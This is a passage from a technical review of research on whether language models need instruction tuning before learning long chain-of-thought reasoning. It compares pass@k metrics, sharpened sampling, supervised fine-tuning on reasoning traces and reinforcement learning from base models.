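| Attempts (k) | Guessing among four choices (GPQA-Diamond) | Guessing an integer from 0 to 999 (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 90% | 0.8% |
| 128 | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 23% |
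| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 64% |

These figures are 1 − 0.75^k and 1 − 0.999^k. At k = 1,024, someone guessing uniformly at random would be expected to get the right answer at least once on 19 of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. A real model doesn't guess uniformly. It may favour small numbers or numbers that appear in the question, which makes a correct guess more likely on some problems and nearly impossible on others.

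Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from valid reasoning by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case. The trained models did about as well, with 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. This is good evidence that base models sometimes solve hard problems through valid reasoning, but six AIME problems are too few to show how much of the coverage at k = 1,024 comes from it.

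Programming would be a better test, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, but their comparisons started from models that had already had instruction tuning or reasoning SFT, so those results can't settle the question for base models.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, which is calculated like pass@k but gives credit only when the answer and the chain of thought are both correct. People can't read hundreds of thousands of solutions, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to judge each one several times. They report results under three rules, which require at least one, most, or all of the judgements to be favourable.

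Measured by ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B again caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the zero-RL model trained from it. Measured by CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The stricter metric made less difference on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found valid solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The base model's pass@k gains on AIME therefore depended heavily on correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

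The result covers one pair of models, and the judge could favour one of them. It graded solutions on completeness as well as accuracy, so it may have rejected terse base-model solutions that a mathematician would accept. Its errors also accumulate over many attempts. If it wrongly approves even a few flawed solutions per thousand, it is likely to approve at least one by k = 1,024. This second problem is less worrying because the trained model kept its lead under the strictest rule.

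Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a valid chain leads to the right answer with probability α and a flawed one with probability β, and a share s of the model's chains are valid. The average reward is then sα + (1−s)β. A valid chain's expected reward exceeds this average by (1−s)(α−β), which is positive whenever valid reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to give the right answer. GRPO reinforces responses that score above average, so in expectation it makes valid reasoning more common. But flawed chains that reach the right answer still earn the full reward. In their training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its solutions were flawed.

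The CoT-Pass@K results weaken the idea that base models already reason well but inconsistently. They don't show that instruction tuning is what base models lack, since DAPO-Qwen-32B had none. Wen and colleagues say that in practice a base model often needs fine-tuning towards "a proper reasoning distribution" before RLVR. That supports a cold start on worked reasoning rather than general instruction tuning.

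### Base and instruct models compared directly

If instruction tuning turns coverage into reliability, an instruct model should lead its base model at k = 1 and lose much of that lead as k grows. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested only k = 20, but on eight pairs of models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. With no worked examples in the prompt, base models scored higher on GSM8K, by as much as 32.7 points for Llama-3-70B. Six of the eight base models also scored higher on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. On MATH500, instruction tuning helped small models a lot. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 67.2% with it and 29.0% without it. For larger models, the gaps between base and instruct versions were smaller, and some favored the base model while others favored the instruct model.

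These scores are hard to compare because the two groups used different decoding methods. The base models used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts each response with a different one of the model's most likely first tokens and then always picks the most likely next token. The instruct models used ordinary random sampling. Varied responses tend to raise pass@20, and chain-of-thought decoding guarantees 20 different first tokens, so the decoding method could account for some or all of the base models' lead. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test both groups with the same sampling method.

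Another likely explanation for the GSM8K gap is the prompt or the way answers were extracted. The instruct version of Llama-3-70B solved about 58% of the problems without examples and 91.5% with eight, and eight examples can't have taught a model of that size grade-school arithmetic. Grading also had a large effect on MATH500, where the base version of Qwen3-14B led its instruct version by 10.8 points with one grading program and by 0.8 with another.

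The largest MedCalc gaps look unreliable. Base models have their two biggest advantages with SmolLM-3B and Llama-3-3B, but the base versions of these two models have identical scores in six of the seven categories. Since the models come from different developers, that is hard to explain except as a copying error.

A better-matched comparison comes from Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, who gave the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same decoding methods. One was *Power-SMC* (2026), which grows many partial answers in parallel and periodically replaces the less promising ones with copies of the others. These are the single-answer scores on MATH500:

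| Decoding method | Base | Instruct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 34.1 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 12.3 |
| Most probable of several samples, by average per token | 67.2% | 77.0% | 9.8 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 6.3 |

Lowering the temperature removed nearly two-thirds of the instruct model's lead, and more elaborate sampling removed over four-fifths. So most of the gap at ordinary settings came from how often the base model sampled unlikely tokens, and sampling changes alone removed it, without training. The experiment capped responses at 1,564 tokens, so it tested only fairly short reasoning.

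### Voting and checking

With a perfect checker, a model could sample up to k times until an answer passed, and its accuracy would equal its pass@k. Imperfect checkers are much less useful on the hardest problems. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, an accepted answer is right 69% of the time. If the model solves it 1% of the time, that falls to 17%. Problems that the model rarely solves contribute a lot to coverage at large k, and much of that coverage would therefore be hard to use.

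Majority voting samples many answers from the model and picks the most common one, so it doesn't need a checker. The right answer only has to get more votes than any single wrong answer, not more than half. If a model is right 20% of the time, voting will usually pick the right answer when the mistakes are scattered, but usually fail when 30% of the answers share the same mistake. Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. It works less well for code because, as *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) notes, many different programs can implement the same solution.

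In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by zero RL and evaluated it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Voting over the base model's 16 answers solved 20 of the 120 problems, or 16.7%. This improvement over the base model's pass@1 is more than two-thirds of the gain from RL and requires no change to the weights, but it uses 16 times as much compute per question. Voting missed 16 of the 36 problems for which the base model had found the right answer at least once. Voting also helped the trained model, which reached 25.8%.

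### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Voting produces a reliable answer from many complete attempts. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get a reliable single response by changing how they sampled from the base model. They aimed to sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability p of each complete response to a power α greater than 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This concentrates probability on the responses that were already most likely and leaves almost none for the improbable ones.

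Low-temperature sampling differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens each token choice separately, without accounting for where that choice leads. Suppose a model can open a solution in two ways. Opening A leads to one complete solution with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three, each with probability 0.2. With α = 2, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so sampling from it produces A 57% of the time. Sampling at the equivalent low temperature squares the total probability of each opening, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and produces A only 31% of the time. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution helps reasoning because it avoids openings that seem good on average but lead to no particularly good solution.

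Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, since that would require adding up every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution when only relative probabilities are known. They set α to 4 and build the response in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. The base model extends the response by one block at temperature 0.25.
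2. The algorithm picks a random position anywhere in the response so far, and the base model rewrites everything from that point to the end of the block.
3. The algorithm compares the two versions. Let x be the current version, x′ the rewrite, and q(x′|x) the probability of proposing x′ from x. It accepts the rewrite with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′|x)]).
4. After ten such attempts, it moves to the next block, and it stops when the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

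The q terms correct for the fact that the sampler proposes some texts more often than others. The algorithm never checks an answer. It uses only the base model's own probabilities, and on MATH500 it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the single-try scores for the two base models in the study, alongside versions trained with GRPO on MATH problems (HumanEval is a programming test):

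| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
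| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval, which the GRPO training did not target. The two models' identical starting scores on HumanEval and GPQA-Diamond may be a copying error, but the MATH500 comparison doesn't depend on them. Lowering the temperature accounts for most of the MATH500 improvement, with 19 of the 25 points gained by the mathematics model and 13 of the 21 gained by the other model.

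Power sampling raised the base model's single-try accuracy from 50% to 75% without changing its weights, so the model already had the ability to answer most of these problems reliably, even though this wasn't apparent with ordinary sampling. However, power-sampled responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged only 679 tokens on MATH500, while the precondition claim is about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

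Zhang and colleagues repeated the method on AIME with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and there it gave no consistent improvement:

| Base model and test | Likeliest token every time | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
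| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is often highly probable under a language model, so a method that favours probable text may produce more of it. Zhang and colleagues did find gains on MATH500, but only of 2 to 4 points. Their ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6, so it had already captured some of the benefit.

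Talwar and colleagues question whether the power distribution explains the gains at all. They argue that existing samplers don't run long enough to reach it and in practice just keep the most probable candidates. Results from a simpler method support this argument. The method generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

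To test the power distribution as a target, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match it closely, using the model's own probabilities as the training signal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way gave the best results of any method they tried, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA-Diamond. The base model collapsed into very short responses. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the most probable responses tend to be short. Talwar and colleagues suggest that chat-template training protects the instruct model by giving it a strong prior on answer length. This is an advantage of instruction tuning for long reasoning, but they observed it in only one pair of models, with one unusual training method. They did not test whether a minimum length or a few complete examples would have protected the base model equally well.

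Sharpening can also make voting less accurate, because it favors the single most probable line of reasoning, while voting depends on several lines reaching the same answer. In the example with two openings, suppose that B's three solutions all reach the right answer and A's single solution is wrong. Ordinary sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time, so that answer wins a vote. With α = 2, its share falls to 43% and it loses. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling reduced voting accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points.

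### A few decisive tokens

To find out what the base model does wrong on a failed attempt, which neither voting nor sharpening identifies, Zhang and colleagues let the RLVR-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base intervene while the base model wrote. At each step, if the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the trained model supplied its top choice. Otherwise, the base model sampled as usual. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

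One of those tokens was always the opening word, "Alright". The base model began its responses in many ways, and sometimes continued the chat template instead of answering. When Zhang and colleagues only forced it to begin with "Alright", it scored 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RLVR. That estimate is shaky because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between repeated runs.

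The later substitutions were harder to imitate. In successful solutions to problems the base model had never solved, about three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording. Only 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait", which people often associate with reasoning models. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%, because the rule forced a pause even when there was nothing to check.

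The mixture of models also kept more of the base model's variety. Its pass@256 was 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So better single answers need not come with the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues observed.

These results fit poorly with the idea that base models lack only the habits of answering a request. Instruction tuning could easily teach a model which word to open with, but the opening word accounted for less than half of the improvement. Most of the rest came from choices that depended on the solution so far, which this model learned to make through reinforcement learning without prior instruction tuning.

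## Supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces

Reasoning SFT trains a model on thousands of solutions from a stronger model. If a base model goes wrong at a few decisive points in a solution, it can learn from examples in which the stronger model gets those points right. The procedure does not require an instruction-tuned starting checkpoint. Several base models have learned long reasoning this way, and some score above 60% on AIME 2024. Most failures involve too little training, poorly suited traces or a very small model, and instruct models fail under the same conditions.

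### Scores that fall before they rise

The most detailed evidence comes from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from base models to keep the effects of earlier post-training out of their results. Their training set had 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one long solution written by Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. They kept only solutions that reached the right answer and were no longer than 16,384 tokens. They trained for eight passes through the data and tested the model at several points during training, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response.

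These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, averaged over three training runs:

| Passes through the data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per MATH500 response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 14.7% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,100 |
| ¼ | 68.2% | 24.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 22,700 |
| ½ | 88.1% | 39.1% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 7,300 |
| 1 | 90.6% | 48.3% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 6,700 |
| 2 | 93.4% | 55.3% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 6,100 |
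| 8 | 95.3% | 66.0% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 5,300 |

A quarter of the way through the first pass, the model scored only a little above chance on GPQA-Diamond, its IFEval score had nearly halved, and its MATH500 responses were 20 times as long as before. By the end of that pass, it had overtaken the untrained model on all three reasoning tests. Its IFEval score took longer to recover, but it did so even though the training data was all mathematics.

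Ren and colleagues saw a similar fall and recovery when they used traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead, and when they replaced the mathematics problems with programming problems. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base fell the most. Its AIME 2024 score dropped from 36.3% to 1.0% after a quarter of a pass, recovered to only 20.0% after a full pass, and finished at 54.7%. The score of Google's Gemma3-27B-Base fluctuated more but rose from 0.7% to 39.3%.

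The long responses at the low point contain much that looks like reasoning. On one geometry problem, the 14-billion-parameter model after half a pass through the training data derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. The fully trained version made an arithmetic mistake, but then solved the problem a second way, detected that the answers disagreed, and found and fixed the error. Ren and colleagues infer that models first pick up the length and phrasing of the traces, and later learn how to use checking and backtracking.

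The early checkpoint rambled, often failed to finish, and ignored instructions it used to follow, but more training on the same traces fixed all of these problems. A researcher who tested only that checkpoint could easily have blamed missing instruction tuning, since one would expect the same behavior from a model that had never learned to answer requests. With Granite, even the results after a full pass through 20,480 examples would have suggested that training a base model to imitate long reasoning makes it worse at AIME problems.

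Comparing the base model with an instruct model at that point might not help, because the two could reach their low points at different times. Testing several checkpoints of each would be more informative. If scores are still rising and responses are still getting shorter, training isn't finished, and the experiment can't yet show what the model is unable to learn.

### Reasoning without better instruction following

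Ren and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears more directly on instruction following, although they designed it for another purpose. Each of their training responses had two parts, a long thinking process and a tidy step-by-step solution. They made a second dataset by deleting the thinking and keeping the solution. Training on it resembles a small dose of instruction tuning, since the model sees requests paired with short, clear, correct responses. These are the final scores from single runs:

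| Base model | AIME 2024, untrained | AIME, full traces | AIME, solutions only | IFEval, untrained | IFEval, full traces | IFEval, solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.7% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 35.0% | 33.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.0% | 30.7% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 47.7% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 47.7% | 13.3% | 54.8% | 56.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.7% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
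| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.7% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 51.1% | 46.9% | 52.6% |

Fine-tuning on the short solutions improved instruction following in all five models and barely changed their AIME scores. Fine-tuning on the full traces greatly improved AIME scores in four models, though IFEval scores fell slightly in two of them. Granite's AIME score rose 18 points while its IFEval score fell 13. So a base model can get much better at long reasoning without getting better at following instructions in general.

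IFEval is demanding, and a model could fail much of it and still try to solve a problem it is given. Ren and colleagues also did not test the sequence in the precondition claim, because they did not go on to train the short-solution models on full traces. We therefore don't know whether the first stage would have made the second more effective.

### More passes through the same examples

The number of examples is a poor guide to the results of reasoning SFT, although papers usually use it to describe the amount of training. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two separate runs with the same batch size and number of updates, one using about 20,000 examples once each and the other using 2,500 examples eight times each. The run with repeated examples scored much higher, with 61.7% against 48.0% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond.

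More varied training data still helped when the number of passes stayed at eight. Training on the full set with larger updates took eight times as much computing and raised the AIME score to 66.0%. Sixteen passes did no general harm as long as the learning rate fell during training. Overtraining lowered scores across the board only when the researchers doubled the learning rate and held it constant.

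Repeating the traces also helped when there were far more of them. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on up to 2.2 million traces and found that scores kept improving until about the fifth pass. They suggest that exposure bias explains this. During training, the model always continues the teacher's text, but when it answers a question it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Fitting the traces closely may keep its reasoning from going astray.

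### Strong and weak base models

The smallest model in the table, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, was no better at mathematics after eight passes than before training. Its MATH500 score fell from 58.9% to 42.9% early in training, then recovered to 56.2%. Its AIME responses still averaged 29,900 tokens by the end, close to the limit. The larger models were more accurate and gave shorter responses, averaging about 23,200 tokens at 4 billion parameters, 19,200 at 8 billion and 16,900 at 14 billion.

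On one number theory problem, the smallest model found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. To see what it had failed to learn, Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that it and the 14-billion-parameter model assigned to each token of 11 long training traces. The larger model had some of its clearest advantages in predicting mathematical terms and words that introduce a change of direction or a check, such as "alternatively", "wait" and "however". The small model could predict much of the routine calculation but was worse at predicting when the teacher would change direction or check its work.

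Training on short solutions raised the small model's GPQA-Diamond score from 14.3% to 27.1%. The first score is below chance, so the untrained model probably often gave no usable answer. After training, it usually gave one, but it was only about as accurate as guessing.

A base model's strength depends on more than its parameter count. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than any of the Qwen3 models in the table, yet after the same training it scored lower on AIME than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its mathematics scores were also much lower before that training, most likely because it had learned less mathematics in pretraining.

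An experiment with Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, supports this explanation. Solutions involve a lot of trial, error and checking but no mathematical knowledge beyond arithmetic. Training only on long Countdown traces raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-8B-Base from 12.0% to 26.0%. InternLM2.5-20B went from 1.7% to 2.3%. The Qwen models appear to have already had enough mathematical knowledge but lacked a method for working through hard problems, while InternLM lacked the knowledge as well.

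### Instruct models degrade too

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Through the Valley* that the early collapse also occurs in instruct models, which is evidence against missing instruction tuning as its cause. They fine-tuned nine instruct models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1. They trained each model separately on datasets of six sizes, from 8,000 to 220,000 examples, rather than following one run over time. Their scores are averages over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500.

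Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces can lower a model's accuracy, an effect called Long CoT Degradation. Gemma-3-1B lost about 75% of its original accuracy after training on 8,000 examples. The effect was worst in models with up to 3 billion parameters, but even Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 50% to 45%. Responses also became much longer, as they did in the base models.

More data helped every model, though by very different amounts. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was well above its starting score after 16,000 examples and reached 66% after 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct needed 32,000 to slightly exceed its starting score. Two models never regained their starting scores, even with 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct finished at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B finished at 15%, down from 24%.

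Luo and colleagues attribute the losses to accumulated errors. The share of Qwen responses that contained reflection rose from under 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 examples, and reflective responses from the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models were about 2,000 tokens longer than non-reflective ones. Longer solutions have more steps that can go wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the model never corrects, a 10-step solution is correct 90% of the time and a 60-step solution only 55% of the time.

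To test this without the complications of real mathematics problems, they wrote 400 arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations each. After fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses to these grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy fell by 30%. Both effects faded with more training data. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish that length caused the drop in accuracy, since a model may write more because it is failing at a problem. Some of the loss on the competition problems could also come from truncation at the 16,384-token limit.

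These results show that instruction tuning isn't sufficient for reliable long reasoning. It could still be necessary, since a model might need both instruction tuning and enough training data. But because a fully instruction-tuned model can collapse in the same way as a base model, a base model's collapse is much weaker evidence that instruction tuning must come first.

### Which traces the model imitates

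Two sets of traces can cover the same problems, reach the same correct answers, and still produce very different models. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected about 500,000 mathematics problems and had both DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve them. They then fine-tuned the same base models on one set of verified solutions or the other:

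| Base model | AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 traces | AIME 2024, gpt-oss traces | Average of five tests, DeepSeek-R1 traces | Average of five tests, gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.1% | 64.5% | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.5% | 82.0% | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1% | 53.8% | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 70.6% | 57.4% | 62.7% |

(Alibaba uses the name "Qwen3-8B" for its post-trained model, so the other three rows are safer evidence about base models.)

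The most striking case is Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 34 points higher on AIME with the other traces than with the DeepSeek-R1 traces. Anyone who had trained it only on the DeepSeek-R1 traces might have concluded that this base model couldn't learn long reasoning, or that it needed instruction tuning first. Li and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations, undertraining and truncation. Tripling the number of training steps didn't close the gap in the two models they tried, and the gap remained with a limit of 96,000 tokens in the three models that could use it.

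The two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, reasoned differently. An AI model labelled each step in their traces as proposing a new approach, developing the current one, checking something, or going back. New proposals made up 33.3% of the steps from DeepSeek-R1 and 22.5% of those from gpt-oss. After one proposal, DeepSeek-R1 moved straight on to another 53% of the time, against 34% for gpt-oss, so it often dropped an idea without working it out. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces did the same, and sometimes returned to ideas they had already abandoned.

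Oddly, the models fitted the DeepSeek-R1 traces more closely. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on those traces and about 0.6 on the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the DeepSeek-R1 traces containing more routine text, which is easy to predict and lowers the average loss. The tokens that mark a turn in the argument were almost as hard to predict in the DeepSeek-R1 traces as in the others. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to reason.

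If excessive branching is harmful, removing the traces that branch most should help, even though it leaves less data. Li and colleagues ranked the DeepSeek-R1 traces by the share of steps containing words like "perhaps" and "alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on only the half with the lowest shares raised its five-test average by 2.2 points and its AIME 2025 score by 5.1, while training it on the other half lowered the average by 1.2 points. For Qwen2.5-7B with a 96,000-token limit, dropping the 10% of traces that branched most added 3.6 points.

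Length itself wasn't the problem. Removing the longest 20% of traces lowered the averages by 2.9 to 6.5 points, perhaps because the longest solutions tend to belong to the hardest problems. In a survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a common view that longer traces work better, but also research in which accuracy peaks at a moderate length that depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability.

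Training on bad data can also do lasting damage. Ren and colleagues replaced their model-written solutions with human-written ones to the same problems. The human-written solutions were short and often skipped steps. Qwen3-8B-Base's scores fell from 12.0% to 7.0% on AIME 2024 and from 29.1% to 7.9% on a programming test, and they recovered little or not at all after eight passes over the data.

### Successful recipes from both kinds of checkpoint

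The best-known reasoning models trained only by imitation are the distilled models that DeepSeek released alongside DeepSeek-R1. They learned from about 800,000 examples. According to Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama version also started from a base model. DeepSeek did not put either model through general instruction tuning first.

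Liu and colleagues trained the same Qwen base model on their own collection of DeepSeek-R1 traces. The base model could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, so the team first adjusted how it encodes token positions so it could handle much longer texts. After supervised training, and before the reinforcement learning that produced the final AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, the model scored 62.0% on AIME 2024 and 48.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 55.5% and 39.0% for DeepSeek's version. The amount of data mattered a great deal. The team trained on seven increasingly large datasets, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and matched DeepSeek's mathematics scores only with the fifth.

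The leading example from an instruct checkpoint is OpenThinker3-7B. The team behind *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* trained it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million traces written by QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model. They tested it against several others that had only supervised training on reasoning traces:

| Model or training data | Starting checkpoint | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
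|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| Nemotron Nano data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1 million | 55.0% | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| AM data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.4 million | 28.3% | 28.7% | 48.3% |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | 350,000 | 57.7% | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | 800,000 | 51.3% | 38.0% | 33.2% |

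An instruct checkpoint produced both the best and the worst AIME scores, and the model with the highest GPQA-Diamond score started from a base model. The three rows that share a checkpoint differ by up to 41 points on AIME 2024, purely because of the data and training method. However, the base models in this table had an advantage in mathematics because Alibaba had given them extra mathematical pretraining.

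A fairer comparison for OpenThinker3-7B is the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B base model that Li and colleagues trained on gpt-oss traces, because OpenThinker3-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which comes from the same base. Li and colleagues' model scored 64.5% on AIME 2024 and 46.7% on AIME 2025. OpenThinker3-7B leads by one or two problems on each test, but it was trained on more than twice as many examples. The two models also differed in teacher, training problems and evaluation software, so the gap is very weak evidence about the effect of instruction tuning.

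Harmon and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the two starting points, across nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training. They counted the questions each model got right before training and wrong afterwards, which they call forgetting, and those that went from wrong to right, then subtracted the changes that lucky guesses would produce. Reasoning training from base models brought large gains in mathematics and logic. It caused about as much forgetting as ordinary instruction tuning of the same base models, with the worst losses on questions about culture.

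When training started from instruct models, the results depended on the amount of data. Small sets of traces caused little forgetting and brought large gains on mathematics problems that require a written answer, but few gains elsewhere. With large sets, Harmon and colleagues found that no single factor (starting checkpoint, data or model size) explained the results. They compared models released by various developers, so neither the traces nor the training settings matched between the two kinds of starting checkpoint. They call for better-controlled experiments.

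They also conclude that much of the improvement from base models came from better instruction following. This suggests that base models can learn to answer requests during reasoning SFT itself, so instruction tuning may not have to come first.

### What explains the failures

Data, training length and model size explain the failures better than a lack of instruction tuning does. On AIME 2024, changing the teacher model raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 34 points, and extending training from one pass over the data to eight raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score by 18. Qwen3-14B-Base also scored 35 points higher than Qwen3-4B-Base after identical training. No comparison of base and instruct checkpoints in these studies isolates a similarly large effect.

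The collapse in the Path-Lock Expert study is consistent with this account. With the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, Ren and colleagues got 30.7% on AIME 2024, between the 20.0% and 50.0% that Wang and colleagues got with their two datasets.

Reliable long chain-of-thought reasoning does not require a separate instruction-tuning stage before reasoning training, at least for mathematics and for open models with 7 billion parameters or more. The question remains open for very small models. Qwen3-1.7B-Base finished slightly below its starting scores in mathematics, while the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct finished slightly above its own. However, the two models differ in pretraining, data and number of examples, and two other small instruct models failed to recover their starting scores, so the comparison is little more than a reason to run a matched experiment.

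Instruction tuning might also reduce the amount of reasoning data a larger model needs, but none of these studies measured this. Some of the base models may already have been trained on instruction data during pretraining. Qwen3-14B-Base followed 64% of IFEval's instructions before any fine-tuning, which would be surprising if its pretraining had included no requests and responses. Gemma3-27B-Base followed only 36%, which makes it a better test, and it still learned to solve 39% of the AIME problems.

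## Reinforcement learning directly from base models

In zero RL, a base model trains only on its own responses, which a program scores. This tests whether instruction tuning must come first, even under the broad definition that counts reasoning SFT as instruction tuning. Base models from several developers have improved at mathematics this way, and the largest have become reliable on competition problems. In the experiment closest to a direct test, general instruction tuning before reinforcement learning made the final model worse.

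### One training step

Most later work follows the procedure that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One step goes as follows:

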